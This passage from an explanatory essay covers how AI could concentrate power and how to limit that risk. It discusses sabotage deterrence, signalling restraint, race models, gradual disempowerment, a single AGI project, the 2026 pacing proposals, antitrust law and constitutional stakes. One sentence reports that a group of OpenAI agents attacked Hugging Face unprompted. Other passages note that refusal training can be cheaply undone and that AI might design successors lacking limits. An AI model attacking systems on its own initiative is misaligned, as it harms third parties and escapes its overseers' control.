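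An AI monopoly might be harder to resist than America's nuclear monopoly was. America needed years to make enough plutonium and uranium for a large arsenal, whereas a developer can run more copies of an AI system as soon as it has the chips. If the system could also protect its owner from retaliation, the military reasons for restraint would be weaker than they were in 1949. The owner's reluctance might then be the only restraint left, and Truman's choices are weak evidence of what another leader would do.

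### The threat of sabotage

Some writers on AI think a monopoly on advanced AI would give its holder overwhelming power. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls this view the dominance doctrine. According to the doctrine, the winner of an intelligence explosion could use its AI to develop new weapons, such as missile defences and cyberattacks that could disable an enemy's nuclear forces, and then force everyone else to stop developing AI.

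Even with better AI, a leader would find it especially hard to become safe from nuclear retaliation. Suppose a rival has 12 missile submarines at sea, and the leader has a 95% chance of destroying each of them before it can fire. If these chances are independent, the leader has only a 54% chance of destroying all 12. Even at 99% for each submarine, there's an 11% chance that at least one survives, and one submarine can destroy many cities. But the chances might not be independent, because a new sensor that could find one submarine might find them all.

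Rivals might act long before they knew whether such an advantage was possible. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that states can deter one another from trying to get it. If one state tries to gain dominance through AI, its rivals can sabotage the project. They could start by spying on it and quietly corrupting its training runs. If that failed, they could attack its power supply or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the "mutual assured destruction" of nuclear deterrence, and believe that the great powers are already roughly in this position.

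The idea has advantages. It doesn't require states to trust one another or sign a treaty, most of the possible attacks fall well short of war, and a large data centre is fragile and hard to hide. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest making the arrangement more stable by telling rivals in advance how a conflict would escalate and by building data centres away from cities.

However, a state that relies on sabotage has to recognise a bid for dominance before it succeeds. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but a project that could lead to dominance may look like an ordinary commercial one. Suppose one of ten large AI projects is a real bid for dominance. If spies have a 90% chance of recognising the real one and a 20% chance of wrongly suspecting each of the others, they will raise 2.7 alarms on average, and only a third of them will be right. A state that acted on every alarm would mostly attack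 harmless projects, but one that waited for better evidence might act too late.

Sabotage may also gain less time than its supporters hope. The developer could keep copies of its AI systems elsewhere, spread its work over many sites, and rebuild with better defences. Rivals would then have to attack again, probably more openly. Attacking a nuclear power's territory could start a war neither side wanted, so the threat may not be believable. Sabotage also preserves the balance only if both sides can do it. A state with much better cyberdefences could continue its own project while disrupting everyone else's, which would make it more likely to win for good.

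Researchers disagree about whether states would launch preventive attacks at all, meaning attacks made because a state expects its rival to become stronger later. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) place Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who consider preventive conflict quite likely, at one extreme and Burdette and colleagues (2025) at the other. Fear of falling behind might also lead states to develop AI recklessly, as the next section discusses.

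### How a leader could show restraint

A leading state can reduce the danger of a preventive attack by convincing its rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if it could. Patell and Guest explore how America might do this. They don't claim this is the best strategy, and they doubt it would fully reassure a rival certain that America was about to gain, and wanted to use, a decisive strategic advantage.

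Partial reassurance could still be enough to prevent an attack. Suppose a rival gives a 50% chance that such an advantage is possible, a 50% chance that America will get it if so, and a 40% chance that America would then use it to destroy the rival's independence. Together, these imply a 10% chance of disaster. If sabotage would halve this to 5% but had a 4% chance of starting an equally disastrous war, the rival would attack. If America's restraint lowered the 40% to 20%, the chance of disaster would fall to 5%. Sabotage would then remove only 2.5 percentage points, less than the 4% risk of war it would add, so the rival would no longer think an attack worth the risk.

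If the rival were already certain that America would gain the advantage, the same reassurance would fail. The chance of disaster would fall from 40% to 20%, but sabotage would still cut it by another 10 percentage points, well above the 4% risk of war. So restraint works best while rivals are unsure what AI can do. Restraint may not have to last forever, because rivals might expect to catch up eventually.

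A leader can easily make a promise it doesn't mean, so it may try to prove that it is sincere by accepting some cost. Patell and Guest consider four kinds of cost. The examples here use an imaginary centre where rivals can inspect American AI systems.

| When the leader pays | Example | Would it restrain an aggressive leader? |
|---|---|---|
| Only if it breaks its promise | It loses its good reputation | Only if the loss exceeds the gains from dominance |
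| At once, whatever it does later | It builds the inspection centre | No, because the money is already gone |
| Later, whatever it does | It pays to run the centre every year | No, because breaking the promise doesn't change the cost |
| At once, with a refund for good behaviour | It leaves a deposit that it loses if it breaks its promise | Only if the deposit is large enough |

In many disputes, an actor can show that it is sincere by spending money that an insincere actor would be unwilling to spend. This doesn't work for a leader trying to show that it won't seek dominance, because an aggressive leader has more reason to spend the money than a restrained one. Suppose a preventive war would leave any leader 50 worse off, and dominating the world would be worth 100 to an aggressive leader and nothing to a restrained one. If spending 30 would prevent the war, the restrained leader would gain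 20 by spending it, while the aggressive leader would gain 120 because it would also get the chance to dominate. Both would spend the money, so rivals couldn't tell from the spending which kind of leader they faced.

A penalty for breaking the promise could distinguish the two leaders, but the aggressive one would have to lose more than 100 from it. Patell and Guest doubt that reputation would be enough. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign enemy, and other countries could do little to punish a state that had outgrown them all. A deposit depends less on other people's opinions, but it could become a weaker deterrent as the economy grew. A deposit worth 10% of a country's output would be worth only 0.1% after output grew a hundredfold.

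A government's intentions can also change. Even if rivals trust the current president, they can't know who will be in office when America gets the advantage, or how so much power will affect that person. Regular diplomacy could help by giving rivals up-to-date evidence of what American leaders want, though those leaders might be lying.

A more ambitious approach, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, is to remove the option of domination altogether. America could build AI systems that lacked the most dangerous abilities, or that refused to use them against other countries even when ordered to. For example, developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave, and train the models accordingly. Special hardware might also prevent chips from running systems with certain abilities, though it could take several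 years to develop.

Rivals would then need to check that the known systems really had these limits and that America had no secret systems. The first check is hard because developers can't yet train models to refuse requests reliably, and anyone with a copy of a model's parameters can cheaply undo much of the training. The second might require rivals to track most of the computing power in America. Inspections could also reveal how to build better AI, which would help the technology spread faster but give America a reason to refuse inspections.

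Even a perfect guarantee about today's systems might not cover what they help create. An AI system that refused to plan an attack could still discover a material or a sensor that made an attack possible. It could also help design a successor without the same limits. Patell and Guest consider requiring each system to help build only successors that keep the guarantee, but this might make mistakes in later systems harder to correct. Someone could also use the same method to lock in much worse principles than respect for sovereignty.

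## When competition itself is the danger

Someone who is afraid of losing a race may take risks that he would never take without rivals. If the race is to build a dangerous technology, it can end in disaster whoever wins. This is the main reason to want to end competition, or at least suspend it.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *µ* and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the AI, which works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. The number *e* measures enmity between teams. At 0 they don't mind who wins, and at 1 they think a rival's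 success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, *µ* and *e* are both 1, and no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Winning is worth *s*, the team's safety level, and losing is worth nothing. If a team lowers its safety by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by one point, which adds *s* points to its expected payoff. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now one point more dangerous, which subtracts half a point. Each team therefore cuts safety until *s* is 1/2, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With *n* teams, each chooses a safety level of *µ*/(*en*), or full safety if that is more than 1.

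The table gives the chance of disaster in other cases where *µ* is 1.

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Extra teams raise the risk because each one is less likely to win anyway, so it has less to lose by cutting precautions. Lower enmity between teams reduces the risk because losing is less bad (the next section discusses how to lower the stakes of a race). Knowledge of the teams' capabilities raises the risk, because a team that knows it is weak can win only by cutting its precautions, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has to cut its own to stay ahead.

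Adding competitors can occasionally make disaster less likely. When *µ* is 10, skill matters much more than risk-taking. If *e* is also 1 and each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 1.3% to 0.5%, because only weak teams gamble and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, since a team with no competitors has no reason to skimp on safety. But they assume any team could make its AI completely safe by going slowly enough. If nobody knows how to do that, a lone team is still dangerous, though it has more time to learn.

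### Selection for whatever competes best

Competition can also do harm slowly, with no final winner. The writer Scott Alexander gives an example in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). A thousand fish farms share a lake, and each would earn $1,000 a month if the water were clean. The waste from each farm costs every farm $1 a month, so if they all pollute, nobody earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month, and if every farm runs one, they all earn $700. But an owner who switches his filter off earns $999, while the others earn $699. Once everyone has copied him, they all earn nothing again, and an owner who switched his filter back on would lose $299 a month.

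Alexander thinks competition becomes dangerous whenever competitors can gain an advantage by giving up something they value. Those who give it up do better, and the others have to follow or disappear. Spare resources, physical limits, the need to please customers and workers, and coordination through laws have all slowed this process, but he expects technology to weaken some of these protections. His solution is a superintelligent AI that shares human values and is powerful enough to stop the competition everywhere.

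Bostrom had made a similar argument in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). Suppose two kinds of digital minds can copy themselves and start in equal numbers. One kind only works, and its population grows by 10% a year, while the other also makes time for friendship, art and play, and grows by 9%. After 500 years the workers outnumber the others by almost 100 to one. Bostrom worries that such minds might even stop being conscious, if unconscious processes could do the same work more efficiently. He argues that only a singleton could control this evolution in the long run, because groups that didn't restrain themselves would outcompete any group that did.

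But a group can be outnumbered without being eliminated. If everyone respects property rights, the slower group can keep what it has and go on enjoying itself. The 9% group in the example is still growing fast, and five centuries is a long time to agree on limits. Selection becomes dangerous when the faster group can take the slower group's resources, or when both must compete for the same limited supply.

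### Institutions that stop needing people

Competition could make people powerless much sooner than that. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that companies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they need humans to work, buy, pay taxes and fight. An organisation that replaces its people with cheaper and better AI gains an advantage, and its competitors then have to do the same. Suppose two insurers let AI decide claims, and each earns $8 per policy when nobody checks the decisions. If one spends $10 per policy on staff to check them, it loses $2 per policy and eventually has to stop checking or close.

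Losses of influence in different areas can reinforce each other. People who lose their wages buy less, so companies have less reason to make what they want. They also pay less tax, so a government that used to depend on them comes to depend on the owners of AI instead. Those owners can then lobby for rules that allow more automation. Nobody has to want this result, whereas Carvalho's argument about elites who no longer need workers assumes that the elites want to be rid of them. It could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its user asked, because users would still be under pressure to compete.

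Pensioners are a partial counterexample. They do little paid work, but they have a lot of influence in many democracies because they vote. People without jobs could also vote for higher taxes on AI companies and use AI to monitor the government. But pensioners have allies among workers, who expect to retire one day and can strike in the meantime. If hardly anyone worked, people without jobs would have few such allies, and no democracy has yet been in that situation.

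### Technologies that everyone must control

Some dangers might need a global authority even if most competition were harmless. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been useful or a mixture of good and bad. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. For example, he imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb at home from glass, metal and a battery. He hypothesises that if technological development continues, civilisation will at some point be extremely likely to be devastated unless the world gets much better at preventive policing and global governance.

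Preventive policing would have to be almost perfect. If one person in a million wanted to cause mass destruction, there would be 8,000 such people in the world. Suppose 80 of them had the means. Police who had a 99% chance of stopping each one would have only a 45% chance of stopping them all. At 99.9% they would have a 92% chance.

Global governance addresses a different problem, in which the technology gives states a strong reason to attack first, or gives many actors a reason to do a little harm each. Even perfect policing within every country wouldn't help if the governments were the danger.

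Bostrom considers an extreme solution in which everyone wears a device that records them constantly, but he doesn't conclude that anyone should build this. He thinks the hypothesis gives a reason for stronger policing and governance, but that other reasons could outweigh it, such as the risk that a tyrant could use the same devices. How much surveillance people would need depends on the technology. Governments can restrict nuclear weapons without watching everyone because enriched uranium is hard to make, but they couldn't do the same for a bomb made from household materials.

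### One project for AGI

A singleton would address all of these dangers because it would have no rivals to race against and could enforce a limit everywhere. Replacing the competing developers of AGI with a single project would be one way to create a singleton.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note by MacAskill and Hadshar, discusses how the first AGI project could become a world government in practice, even if nobody planned it. The project's board would decide whom its systems obeyed. If a very large intelligence explosion followed, the project might be able to automate most of the economy, quickly build an army and disarm everyone else. It would then share power only if it chose to. MacAskill and Hadshar think a private company is the least likely to get that far, because its government could take it over. Other countries could also restrain a national project by threatening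 war or withholding parts needed to make chips.

They propose several conditions that would make such an outcome less dangerous.

| Condition | Reason | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A government project instead of a company | Nobody designed company boards to hold political power | Governments may face fewer checks than companies |
| Control by several democracies | The others can resist if one becomes authoritarian | They might act together against everyone else |
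| A time limit, after which members renegotiate | People could design something better later, with AI's help | Somebody must be able to make the project obey it |
| Fixed votes, weighted by country | No country can gain votes by rapidly increasing its population | The weights may stop matching the populations |
| Benefits and guarantees of sovereignty for outsiders | They have less reason to steal the AI or attack | They have to believe the guarantees |

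MacAskill and Hadshar themselves raise the difficulties about governments and voting weights. They cite Intelsat, an international satellite organisation whose members started with an interim agreement, as a precedent for a time limit. They would leave authoritarian countries out of the project, partly because America is unlikely to give up so much power to a global democracy. They also cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be good, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join.

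They describe their conclusions as weakly held. They argue only that the prospect of an accidental world government makes these features more desirable. A government project could still be a bad idea overall, for example if governments were worse than companies at keeping AI under control.

### Whether the project would become the winner

In the race model, any AI that does what its makers want is a success. But when *e* is 1, the losing teams consider another team's success as bad as a disaster. Merging all the teams reassures only those who have a say in the merged team, and everyone else could still end up with a permanent ruler.

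In *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (2026), a forum copy of their note, MacAskill and Hadshar estimate the risk of autocracy with a simple model. Suppose each democratic leader has a 20% chance of having authoritarian impulses. If the project could become autocratic only if four leaders all agreed, the chance is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%.

This result depends on the voting rules. Suppose America has 40% of the votes, three allies have 20% each, and a simple majority can change how the project works. America and any one ally would have a majority, as would the three allies together. The chance that leaders with authoritarian impulses control a majority is then about 10%, roughly 65 times the original figure. Requiring unanimity would lower that chance again, but would also let any one country block a necessary correction.

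The model also treats the leaders as independent, although a war or a popular ideology could affect them all. Suppose there's a 10% chance of a crisis in which each leader has a 65% chance of turning authoritarian, and that otherwise each has a 15% chance. Each leader's overall chance is still 20%, but the chance that all four turn authoritarian rises to 1.8%. A commenter on the forum suggests that similar factions could win in several member countries at once, because voters often agree more with like-minded foreigners than with their opponents at home.

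Votes also matter only if the members can enforce the result. A country with all the data centres on its territory might ignore a vote, or refuse to leave when the time limit expired. The other members would need working copies of the AI, or a way to shut it down, and enough force to protect them. A safe single project would therefore have to keep power dispersed among its own members. A project with no rivals would also depend less on human workers and soldiers than any competing state, so it could complete the disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

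The single project may still be the better choice. Suppose a race has a 20% chance of ending in disaster and a 10% chance of ending in permanent tyranny, and a single project would reduce the chance of disaster to 5%. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the project is better as long as its own chance of becoming a tyranny is below 25%. A project under one leader, with a 20% chance of tyranny, would be narrowly better than the race. But if the competitors could halve the race's chance of disaster by slowing down, the limit would fall to 15%, and only the four-country project, with a 10% chance of tyranny, would still be better. The case for a single project therefore depends partly on how well competitors can slow down without merging.

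### The calls to slow down in 2026

AI companies find it hard to slow down alone. In February 2026, Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards (*Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*). Under the new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) reports that in June Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so too. A company in the race model would behave in much the same way, since it can take more precautions when its rivals are further behind or more careful themselves.

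In July, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wanted the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing down if necessary, but they didn't ask for a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Fortune (2026) adds that this would require ways to verify a slowdown and to hold every company to the same rules at the same time. The signatories disagreed about a lot. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred planning to panicking. Alex Zhao of OpenAI warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

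Anthropic's chief executive went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and in July a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, without anyone asking them to. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it to improve alignment. He wants outside evaluators to work inside each company, developers in democratic countries to agree on standards and limits, and governments to seek agreement with authoritarian countries.

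Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed to admit evaluators too. In posts quoted in ETV Bharat's *Sam Altman Warns Of Dystopian Results If AI Used To Impress Worldview* (2026), he named two dangers: losing control of AI, and letting one person, company or country gain too much power. He called the way between them a "narrow middle path". Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman reveals ‘two ways AI progress could go very badly’* reports that he also said pacing did not mean stopping.

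A slowdown can protect whoever is ahead when it begins. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow, and asks whether the industry should regulate itself. Amodei wrote that developers could gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto) reports that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to preserve American hegemony. President Trump rejected a slowdown for nearly the opposite reason, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Amodei's motives don't settle whether his argument is right, but rivals are unlikely to accept a pace they believe the leader has set for its own benefit.

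### Whether competitors may agree to slow down

American companies that slowed down together might also break the law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts weigh the benefits of most agreements against their harm to competition, but they condemn some kinds, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, without considering any justification. Felstead warns that a court could see a joint pause as a limit on output. The inspections and penalties needed to enforce a pause would also be evidence of an agreement. Even a court that did consider justifications might not accept safety as one. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding on price would endanger the public.

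Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for certain conversations about safety. The companies' request may have grown since then. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson said in September that people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both regulation and an antitrust exemption. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* quotes him as saying that such companies are asking for barriers to protect themselves from newcomers. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

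Cooperation on safety can turn into an agreement to do less. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* cites European carmakers that worked together on technology to reduce emissions, then agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about $1 billion.

Altman and several current and former officials think companies can cooperate on safety without an antitrust exemption. Their view is fairly convincing for sharing information about threats, which the authorities explicitly supported for cybersecurity in 2014. But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that the 2014 policy doesn't necessarily cover agreements about how fast to develop AI or when to release it. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* also finds only partial protection in existing law. In November 2026, The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update*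 reported that a new lawsuit had accused leading developers of coordinating to slow AI down, so a court may have to decide whether such coordination is legal.

Congress could avoid most of the problem by requiring all the leading developers to slow down under certain conditions because, as Felstead explains, companies that obey a law aren't conspiring. A law would also partly answer Karpf, since voters can replace the people who set the pace.

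### Limiting speed without ending the contest

Amodei proposed such a law on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Under the proposal, as described in Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor, except for work on safety. Regulators could extend the wait, and could block models whose abilities had passed certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Amodei didn't say what the thresholds should be. Anthropic had already postponed training its next model by at least six weeks.

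Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using each new leading model to improve the abilities of later ones. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that once AI is improving itself, it might need six more generations to reach a critical level. In that case, the 14-day waits would add only 12 weeks in total, while waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, roughly the year or two that Amodei hoped to gain.

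A fixed wait matters more as research speeds up. If a new generation takes four months to build, a 90-day wait stretches this to about seven. If AI cuts the building time to one month, the wait stretches it to about four, so progress is only a quarter as fast. If two companies are three months apart and both wait, the gap stays at three months, but the leader has less chance to turn it into an enormous gap in ability. Pacing could therefore reduce the risk of a decisive victory as well as the risk of an accident, provided that nobody evades it.

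Pacing keeps several developers in business and competing for customers, staff and discoveries. A single project would end that rivalry. A ban falls in between, since companies could still compete over everything except the banned technology. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Casar argues that people must ban AI too powerful for them to control. A slower race would still lead to such AI if nobody learned how to control it in the meantime. However, a ban would last longer than a 90-day wait, and anyone who secretly broke it would stand to gain more.

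All these measures need an enforcer, but some need a less powerful one than others. A world government would have authority over everything, whereas a regulator that can delay an AI model has no army and can't raise taxes. The regulator could still misuse its power by delaying the models of companies that had criticised the president. The California court's finding of retaliation in Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War shows this worry is realistic. Congress could make such abuse harder by fixing the thresholds in advance, letting developers appeal to the courts, and making the regulator's powers expire unless Congress voted to renew them.

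## Rules that limit what a winner can take

Rules can slow a contest, as when a regulator delays new AI models, or they can limit what the winner can take without changing the pace. Under the second kind of rule, companies still compete for customers and parties for office, but the difference between what the winner and the loser end up with stays small enough for the loser to survive and try again.

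### Why losers accept defeat

After an election, people who command an army sometimes hand power to people who don't. In *Minimalist Conception of Democracy*, the political scientist Adam Przeworski explains this without assuming that anyone feels a duty to obey the result. He imagines that a coin toss decides who governs. The losers might gain this term by rebelling, but they may do better over many terms by waiting for a toss they win. The winners would like to cancel the next toss, but they may choose to risk losing office rather than provoke a violent revolt.

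Suppose a party gets 10 for each term in office and 2 for each term in opposition. Its discount factor is 0.9, so it values each term at nine tenths of the one before. The party has just lost an election and has a 0.4 chance of winning each later term. A revolt would be worth 30 in total, after allowing for the chance of failure. If the party accepts defeat, it gets 2 now and can expect 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 2 = 5.2 in each later term. All the later terms together count for nine times as much as one term today, so accepting defeat is worth 2 + 9 × 5.2 = 48.8. The party accepts because this is more than the 30 it would get from a revolt.

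If the winner can entrench itself, the losing party gets 2 in every term, so accepting defeat is worth only 2 + 9 × 2 = 20 and the party does better by revolting. Any chance above about 14% of winning future elections is enough to keep it peaceful, so its chances don't have to be equal to the winner's.

The winner's choice depends on whether the loser would revolt. If the winner holds elections and wins 60% of them, its expected payoff is 71.2. Ruling forever without resistance would give it 100, so only the threat of revolt keeps it from trying. If robot soldiers and surveillance cut the value of a revolt to the loser from 30 to 15, the loser would accept permanent defeat, and the winner could rule forever and get 100.

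Przeworski argues that when most people are about equally strong, an election shows roughly who would win a civil war, which gives the losers a reason to accept the result. He says votes no longer show this once war depends on professionals and technology. Rulers can still learn from votes who might rebel and over what, but that matters less to a ruler who has nothing to fear from rebels.

He also explains why rivals take turns instead of agreeing on a fixed division of power. No agreement can cover every situation, so somebody has to decide the cases it leaves out. If the same side always decided, it could use its decisions to grow strong enough to discard the agreement.

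The historical record fits this account but doesn't prove it. Przeworski reports that democracies were more likely to fall when one party held over two thirds of the seats in the legislature, and were most stable when the head of government changed every two to five years. But a party may win two thirds of the seats because its opponents are already too frightened to campaign. Wealth also mattered far more than seat share or turnover. In his data, which end in the 1990s, no democracy fell in a country richer than Argentina was in 1976. Peaceful handovers are also rare. As of 2008, 68 countries had never had one between parties as the result of an election, according to LSE's *Peaceful transitions of power have been rare in modern states* (2014).

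### How constitutions lower the stakes

Rodriguez and Weingast (2025) argue in *Constitutional Stability and the Role of Countermajoritarian Rules* that every successful constitution limits the stakes of power. Powerful groups that feel threatened by the governing party tend to support action outside the constitution to protect themselves. Rules that limit a majority, such as protections for property or a veto for smaller regions, therefore make government less responsive but more likely to survive.

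Suppose the constitution in the example moves 2 per term from the winner to the loser, so that winning is worth 8 a term and losing is worth 4. A revolt is still worth 30. The table shows what accepting defeat is worth to different losers.

| Loser's chance of winning each later term | Winning pays 10, losing pays 2 | Winning pays 8, losing pays 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 48.8 | 54.4 |
| 5% | 23.6 | 41.8 |
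| 0% | 20 | 40 |

The change most affects a group that will almost never win, such as a small religious minority. Such a group would have revolted under the first arrangement but stays peaceful under the second.

As the last row shows, a drawback of smaller stakes is that even a loser who can never win again prefers defeat to revolt, so nobody would resist a winner who abolished elections. Smaller stakes also halve what the winner of 60% of elections would gain by abolishing them, from 28.8 to 14.4, but that winner would still gain. A society that wants power to remain contestable therefore has to protect future contests as well as the losers.

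Limits of this kind also protect whoever can cause trouble, whether or not they deserve it. Mittal and Weingast (2013), in *Self-Enforcing Constitutions*, argue that American democracy would have been self-enforcing by about 1800 but for slavery. For decades Congress kept the number of free and slave states roughly equal, which let the South block laws in the Senate. This reduced how much slaveholders could lose in national politics, but it harmed the people they enslaved and did not prevent the Civil War. In an economy run by AI, the owners of data centres might be the ones who can cause trouble, and a constitution designed only for stability would protect them first.

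In *Democracy as an equilibrium*, Przeworski (2005) doubts that written rules matter much. In his model, parties in rich countries limit what they take from one another because everyone has too much to lose in a struggle for dictatorship, so democracy can last without a constitution. If he's right, new rules can do little once force is no longer balanced. Weingast gives rules a larger role, but in his work too they hold only while powerful people gain by keeping them.

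### Smaller prizes and costly races

Stakes also affect how hard people compete. In a contest model that the economist Gordon Tullock studied, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. Suppose two equal sides compete for 100 and each spends 25. If the winner takes everything, spending one more unit raises a side's chance of winning by about one percentage point, which is worth about 1. That only matches the extra spending, so neither side gains by spending more or less. In general, each side spends a quarter of the stakes.

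| Winner gets | Loser keeps | Stakes | Each side spends | Average left for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 25 | 25 |
| 80 | 20 | 60 | 15 | 35 |
| 60 | 40 | 20 | 5 | 45 |

Letting the loser keep 40 cuts spending by four fifths, although the winner still gets 50% more than the loser. Entrenchment increases spending. If one victory also brought the whole prize in every later round, the stakes would be 1,000 at a discount factor of 0.9, and each side would spend 250 immediately.

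The model treats spending as waste, but a race to build better AI also produces medicines and software, and smaller prizes might mean fewer of them. It also assumes that the two sides are equally able and care only about the prize, whereas real competitors may want glory or fear what a rival would do with power. It leaves out the risk that hurrying causes a disaster. The race model in the previous section includes that risk, and there too lower stakes (less enmity between the teams) made both sides more careful. Both models assume that somebody can make the winner hand over the loser's share.

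### Antitrust and structural separation

Antitrust law can stop a company from using one monopoly to win another, or from buying challengers that might displace it. Personal AI agents, which send emails and make purchases for their users, show why this could matter. Von Thun (2026) argues in *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger* that people can easily switch between AI models but would find it much harder to leave an agent that knows their preferences and has access to their bank and calendar. Google already bundles its agent with Search and Android, Meta with WhatsApp and Instagram, and Microsoft with Office. Among other remedies, he suggests interoperability rules that would make these companies let rival agents work with their services. Von Thun works for the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, and he accepts that competition between agents is currently fierce.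 Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) reports that American, European and British authorities are already taking action over AI bundling.

Lawsuits are slow, however. The Department of Justice sued Google over its advertising technology in January 2023. Judge Leonie Brinkema found in April 2025 that Google had illegal monopolies, and she ordered remedies in September 2026. A lead that doubled every year would have grown about twelvefold between the complaint and the remedies. According to The Legal 500, she refused to make Google sell its advertising exchange. She ordered it to work with an open-source bidding system, let publishers export their data and accept six years of monitoring. Hendrix (2026) points out in *AI Hype Helped Google Dodge an Antitrust Breakup. What Comes Next?* that the judge in the search case didn't break up Google either.

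Authorities can stop a merger much faster because they can act before the companies combine. This may matter if AI companies run short of money. *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (Wheeler, 2026) warns that dominant companies could absorb their rivals in a crash, as happened with railways, unless regulators act first. But a court might allow such a merger if the smaller company would otherwise go bankrupt.

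American antitrust law forbids companies to gain or keep a monopoly by unfair means, but a company that won simply by automating its research first would have broken no rule. Structural separation could fill part of this gap. It forbids one company to own both an essential facility and the businesses that depend on it, even if the company has done nothing wrong. In 1906, for example, Congress barred railways from carrying most goods that they had produced themselves. A similar rule for AI might stop cloud companies from owning shares in the developers that rent their computers. But the developers would lose some of their main investors, and one of them could still pull ahead of the others.

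Governments may not want to use these powers. Carvalho calls competition policy a critical tool, but in a scenario he describes, it fails. Under pressure from foreign rivals, politicians exempt AI companies from ordinary rules. The companies use this advantage to buy up energy, logistics and other industries, and then become partners of the security services. They could eventually put pressure on whole countries by cutting off access to AI. In the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), President Trump states that America must achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". A government with that aim has a reason to protect its strongest companies.

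### Keeping wealth out of politics

A company with most of an industry's profits could use them to win elections or write its own regulations. Limits on donations, lobbying and media ownership are meant to keep economic power from becoming political power. They can work by the next election, much sooner than an antitrust case could. But in America, the Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that Congress can't cap what people spend on their own political messages, and in 2010 it extended this freedom to companies. The main American law on officials' conflicts of interest also doesn't cover the president or vice president.

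Donations may also become less important. If millions of people ask the same AI agent which candidate would suit them, its owner can influence an election without donating. A rule to limit this would have to cover how the agent answers, which would give the officials who enforce it influence over political speech.

In Mint, Basu proposes to reduce the fortunes themselves through a special tax on the super-rich, with the proceeds going to people on low incomes. If a fortune grows by 10% a year, a 2% yearly tax would make it double about every nine years instead of every seven. The difference becomes large over a lifetime, but the same tax would hardly slow a fortune that doubled every year. Owners could also move abroad, so several countries would have to coordinate the tax.

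### The windfall clause and shared ownership

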